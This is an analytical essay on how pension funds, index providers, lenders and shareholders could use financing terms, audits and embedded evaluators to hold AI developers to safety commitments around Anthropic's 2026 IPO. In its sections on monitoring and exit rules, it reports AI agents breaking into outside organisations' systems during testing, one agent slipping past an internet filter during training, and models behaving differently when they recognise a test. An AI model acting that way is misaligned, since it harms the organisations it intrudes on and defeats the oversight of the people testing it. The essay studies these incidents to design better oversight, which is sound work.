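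In the June letter, the officials also objected to early insider sales at SpaceX because such sales can make it harder for investors to sue. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained a serious falsehood, such as a claim to have carried out safety tests that never took place. But they must show that their own shares came from that offering. If insiders can sell other shares soon afterwards, the two kinds mix on the exchange, and later buyers can't tell which kind they own. The same problem applies to Anthropic, which let employees sell some of their shares from the first day of trading.

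### The order book, the price and the money

Neither letter visibly reduced demand. Gulf News' *Hot demand lifts Anthropic IPO price to $83 a share* cites a CNBC report that institutions placed orders for about $400 billion of Anthropic's shares and individual investors for about $100 billion. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each on 10 November and sold 980 million at $83 eight days later.

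The share sale raised $81.3 billion. The banks running it then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, so later reports give a total of $93.5 billion. The seven suppliers paid their $26 billion in a separate sale at the same price.

These figures allow a rough test of whether investors could hold out together for safety conditions. Investors placed $500 billion of orders for $81.3 billion of shares, so those behind about 84% of the orders could have walked away and Anthropic would still have sold everything. Real demand was smaller, because investors ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. But even if real demand was half as large, investors behind about two-thirds of it would have had to insist on conditions to leave any shares unsold.

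OpenAI, by contrast, had to cut the target for its private round that autumn. Investors were nervous when both companies were selling, so the number of willing financiers seems to depend heavily on the company and how it sells. A private round has perhaps a few dozen serious buyers, who negotiate terms, while the many thousands of buyers in a public offering can only accept the terms or stay away.

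Staying away has been costly so far. Investors in Anthropic's private round in May paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The IPO price six months later was 41% higher, so a pension fund that turned down $100 million of shares in May would have missed a gain of $41 million.

Anthropic's share price swung widely after the offering. It closed at just over $97 on the first day, 19 November (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, 2026). Within three trading days it had fallen to around $78, below the offer price (finanzen.at, *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT*, 2026). By 3 December it had recovered to about $121 (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*).

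MarketBeat's automatically generated report *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists news that Amodei had postponed the main training of the next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the report, 30 November. Investors were also reacting to Anthropic's entry into a major share index, so the rise doesn't show that they welcomed the delay. It does suggest that a delay of several weeks need not cause the collapse in share price that managers who fear shareholders might expect.

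### How index rules turn pension funds into shareholders

Many of the people Levine represents will own Anthropic shares whatever he thinks of the company. New York City's funds track the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large and small US companies. Once the index includes Anthropic, the funds "automatically become long-term investors", a spokesperson for Levine's office told AFP.

Index providers choose companies by applying published rules on size, place of listing and how many shares people can freely trade. No major general index has a rule about testing AI models. If Anthropic made up 0.5% of an index, a pension fund with $100 billion tracking that index would have to hold about $500 million of Anthropic shares.

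Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, but it must trade for at least 12 months before it can enter the S&P 500. The Nasdaq-100 matters because one fund that tracks it, Invesco's QQQ, holds about $457 billion, according to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026). Before trading began, the research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy about $19 billion of Anthropic shares, or 28% of the offering at its original size.

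That demand weakens any boycott, since index funds buy regardless of safety and help support the price. This demand may also grow. Many indices count only shares that are free to trade, and Anthropic's contracts bar most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the founders and other large holders for up to a year. As these limits expire, Anthropic's weight in such indices will rise, and the funds that track them will have to buy more just as insiders become free to sell.

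Officials have started to object to the rules themselves. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general warned the US securities regulator that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI after a listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about Sam Altman's personal investments, not the safety of OpenAI's models. The treasurers of Oregon and Illinois, along with Maryland's comptroller, protested against index rule changes that would make their funds hold SpaceX, according to a report carried by vincemag.

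Index providers may be a better target than individual developers, because one rule can reach every company that wants to join a provider's index. Providers have already set rules on shareholder voting rights. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped admitting companies with more than one class of voting shares to the S&P 500, though it dropped the rule in 2023. FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 3000, requires public investors to hold more than 5% of a company's votes.

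An index provider could similarly refuse to admit a developer that did not allow outside testing. A company as large as Anthropic might accept that condition because index funds would then automatically buy tens of billions of dollars of its shares. But index providers earn fees from funds that want to own the whole market, and an index that left out one of the world's most valuable companies would be less useful to them. Providers would face the same pressure that led Norway to suspend its exclusions.

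### Votes on AI at listed companies

Pension funds that become shareholders through an index can at least vote, or ask their fund manager to vote on their behalf. In the United States, shareholders can also submit proposals to a company's annual meeting. They use most of these proposals to request a report, and the board can ignore the result even if a majority votes in favour.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all faced shareholder proposals on AI. In 2025, for example, shareholders asked Amazon and Meta to report on how they obtain and use data for their AI systems. None of the AI proposals at the four companies passed that year. Most concerned data, misinformation, advertising or human rights, and had little to do with catastrophic accidents.

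Votes at Alphabet and Meta understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg about 60% at Meta. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share. If a founder votes against a proposal, support among everyone else is:

Support among other shareholders = share of all votes in favour ÷ (1 − founder's share of votes)

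In 2024, a proposal for Meta to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation won about 17% of the votes. Shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg hold about 40% of the votes, so this implies about 42% support among them, and probably more because many small holders do not vote. At Microsoft, a December 2024 proposal for a report on the sources of its AI training data won about 36%. Meta's other shareholders therefore seem to have supported their proposal at least as strongly as Microsoft's shareholders supported theirs, although the published result was less than half as high.

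The difference affects what a vote can achieve. At Microsoft or Amazon, the next proposal could pass if the largest fund managers switched to supporting it, and a board that loses a vote usually finds it awkward to do nothing. At Alphabet and Meta, a proposal the founders oppose would fail even if every other shareholder voted for it. Anthropic's founders can also defeat proposals on general matters with their 50.1%, so a pension fund that wants outside testing there can use its vote to embarrass the company but can't win without them.

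## Whether investors can tell if safety promises are kept

A financier has to find out that a developer broke a safety promise before it can respond by withholding a payment or selling its shares. A bank that lends to ranchers can check on a client by comparing satellite images with a map of the client's land, but an AI developer's broken promises are harder to see from outside. A model released without testing looks the same to customers as a tested one, and if engineers switch off a safeguard because it slows down training, only their colleagues may know.

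An investor who learns only that a model passed a test can't be sure how it will behave in use. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test.

Many of the risks also arise before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during internal testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the earlier testing itself, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument. If a covenant had required only outside tests before release, those tests would have missed the break-in.

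### What a monitor would need

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. The auditors would look at the whole company as well as its models, because a well-tested model can still do damage if the company gives it too much freedom on the company's computers. They would need to study the models' inner workings, read records of training and safety decisions, see how the company divides its computing power, and interview staff.

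The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next level requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now investors can't be sure that a determined developer hasn't fooled the auditor.

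Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. A lender that pays a tranche every six months would need a fresh report for each payment, and another after any serious incident.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks. They would check at least three things: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government. The proposal doesn't have them take these concerns to investors, so a lender that wants early warning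 would have to require it in the loan agreement.

A monitor also has to judge the company against some standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing the developer's own safety claims. For example, if a developer claimed that none of its agents could reach the internet without approval, evaluators would try to disprove that claim. Such a test can produce a clear answer, but a developer could choose claims that are easy to satisfy. An investor can prevent that by naming the claims in the contract.

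Most investors would not see the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving it to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, while outsiders read a summary or redacted version. A large lender could negotiate for the full text in confidence. If the company is listed, securities law generally stops shareholders from trading on important information they received in confidence, so a fund that privately learned of a serious breach at Anthropic might have to wait for the news to become public before it could sell.

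Another problem is who pays the auditor. A palm oil grower normally pays its own, and Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore alternatives to that model for AI. Financiers could pay instead. A yearly fee of 0.1% on a $10 billion financing would raise $10 million a year for monitoring. But few qualified evaluators are available to hire, and several people who wrote the Brundage paper work for organisations that could win this business, including Apollo Research and METR.

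### How far Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their pledges

METR tried embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

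In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

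OpenAI announced four pilot projects on 16 November. It agreed to let Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, examine whether its models deceive people and whether its own tests would detect the deception. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than independent monitoring.

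The published terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
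| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which can stop a release. Apollo's evaluators may talk only to staff OpenAI has authorised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

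In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right based on the published terms, though OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators has also drawn criticism. The company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

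Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily. An investor could make the arrangements harder to abandon by paying each tranche of its investment only if the evaluators still had the agreed access.

### What investors learned from METR's reports

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

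This gave investors information they could not have obtained themselves, but they couldn't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

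That concern is reasonable, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR study, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found almost no redactions that affected its conclusions. For investors, the practical solution may be to have an evaluator who has seen everything state briefly whether the developer met the condition, how confident the evaluator is, and whether the redacted evidence mattered.

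### The audits that Illinois will require

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law also requires them to publish a framework that includes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. According to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the auditor must check whether the company complies with the section that contains these duties.

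Unlike the pledges, the legal duty can't be dropped by a developer when investors stop asking, and it also covers companies that have made no comparable promise. But the developer writes its own framework and hires the auditor, and a yearly audit is infrequent for companies that release new models every few months. An investor could ask for the audit report before paying a tranche and use embedded evaluators between audits.

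### Scoring the White House commitments

Without access to a company, outsiders can only check what it publishes. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the safety commitments that AI companies began making to the US government in 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

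The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, even though it might have had good security reasons not to publish. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produced either.

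Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company acted against the same goal in other ways. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The company's later settlement of up to $18 billion over children's safety covers more than AI, but it suggests that investors can learn little about risk from such a point.

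The study by Wang and colleagues is more useful as a guide to writing conditions. They recommend commitments that fit the particular company and specify what evidence would show that it has kept them. One of the original commitments, "Empower trust and safety teams", does not meet this standard. A covenant could instead require the head of safety to approve every release in writing and give an evaluator the right to inspect the approvals.

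### Promises that the developer can rewrite

Instead of writing its own standard, an investor might require a developer to follow the safety policy it already has. But the developer can usually change that policy. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, then dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

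Suppose a bank had signed a loan in January that required Anthropic to "follow its Responsible Scaling Policy". If Anthropic had continued work in March on a model without adequate safeguards because a rival was close behind, it could have argued that the new policy allowed this. If the contract had instead quoted the policy's January text, the bank could have withheld the next payment.

Copying the text creates a different problem, because the copied version will not cover dangers that people discover later. The parties could instead let the developer strengthen its policy freely but require an independent evaluator's consent to weaken it. They might still disagree about what counts as weakening. For example, Anthropic's February revision removed the pledge to pause but made regular risk reports a central part of the policy. METR's reviews of those reports gave outsiders information they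 would otherwise have lacked.

A developer may also decide for itself whether it has reached a threshold in its policy. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a loan had required extra safeguards at a factor of two, billions of dollars could have depended on whether the figure had reached two.

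METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A contract should therefore specify who measures whether a threshold has been crossed and what the parties should do if the result is uncertain.

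### An exit rule applied to the incidents of 2026

Suppose a pension fund had adopted an exit rule at the start of 2026. If a developer's model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, the fund would provide no new money until an independent evaluator confirmed that the developer had fixed the cause. The developer would have 60 days to do so before the fund cancelled any remaining tranches. Both OpenAI and Anthropic would have triggered the rule:

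| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Models broke into Hugging Face during a security test | Models broke into three organisations during faulty security tests |
| When | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| When the company knew | 20 July | Unclear |
| When investors could know | 16 July for the break-in, later for OpenAI's role | 30 July |
| Known change in financing | None | None |

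Investors could first learn of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August 2026. The OpenAI dates come from the company's own technical report of that month.

The 60 days would have ended on 18 September if they had started when OpenAI identified its agents, or on 25 October if they had started with the detailed reports. The difference matters because on 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Sending a question to a chatbot may not count as unauthorised access to someone's system, but an evaluator would have struggled to confirm that OpenAI had fixed its containment problems.

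The fund would have had leverage then, because OpenAI was trying to raise money in the autumn. But the investors who hesitated were worried about returns, and none is known to have withdrawn or demanded new terms because of the break-in.

The rule would have worked less well for Anthropic. The company disclosed its incidents on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, at least three months after the earliest one. It had raised $65 billion in between, in its May funding round. Anthropic may not have known about the incidents at the time, or may have told some investors in confidence. If neither the company nor its investors knew, even a well-written exit rule would have done nothing when the largest sum was at stake. In November, the company sold shares to the public without difficulty.

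The fund may have many more incidents to judge. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear how many of the 80 involved outside systems. A rule that treated them all alike would be too blunt, so the fund would need to grade incidents by the harm they caused and by whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings.

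### When penalties encourage silence

An exit rule can also give a developer a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a developer will lose a $2.5 billion tranche if outsiders learn that its model broke into another company's systems, and there is a 20% chance that they will find out if it doesn't report the incident. Its expected loss is $500 million if it keeps quiet, compared with a certain loss of $2.5 billion if it reports. The rule would also favour a competitor that hid a similar incident over a developer that reported one.

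A contract can instead penalise late disclosure. The developer might have to report an incident within three days of discovering it, pay for an outside investigation and fix the cause. If this costs $100 million, and hiding the incident still puts the full $2.5 billion at risk, honesty is cheaper as long as the chance of discovery is above 4%:

Minimum chance of discovery = cost of reporting ÷ penalty for hiding

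US aviation regulators use a similar approach. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

A developer might then have less reason to prevent incidents. The contract can address this by penalising missing safeguards separately, whether or not they have led to an incident. For example, a developer that let its agents run without the agreed monitoring would lose money even if nothing went wrong.

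A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents. The parties could require the developer to keep records of what its agents do and let evaluators search those records. They could then start the deadline when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

Staff can also reveal incidents, but they may be afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. A financing contract could protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions and require the developer to tell staff about that protection.

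Investors may also keep a report of an incident private, because the news could lower the value of their shares in the developer. The contract should therefore require the developer to notify the independent evaluator at the same time as the investor, and give the evaluator the right to publish.
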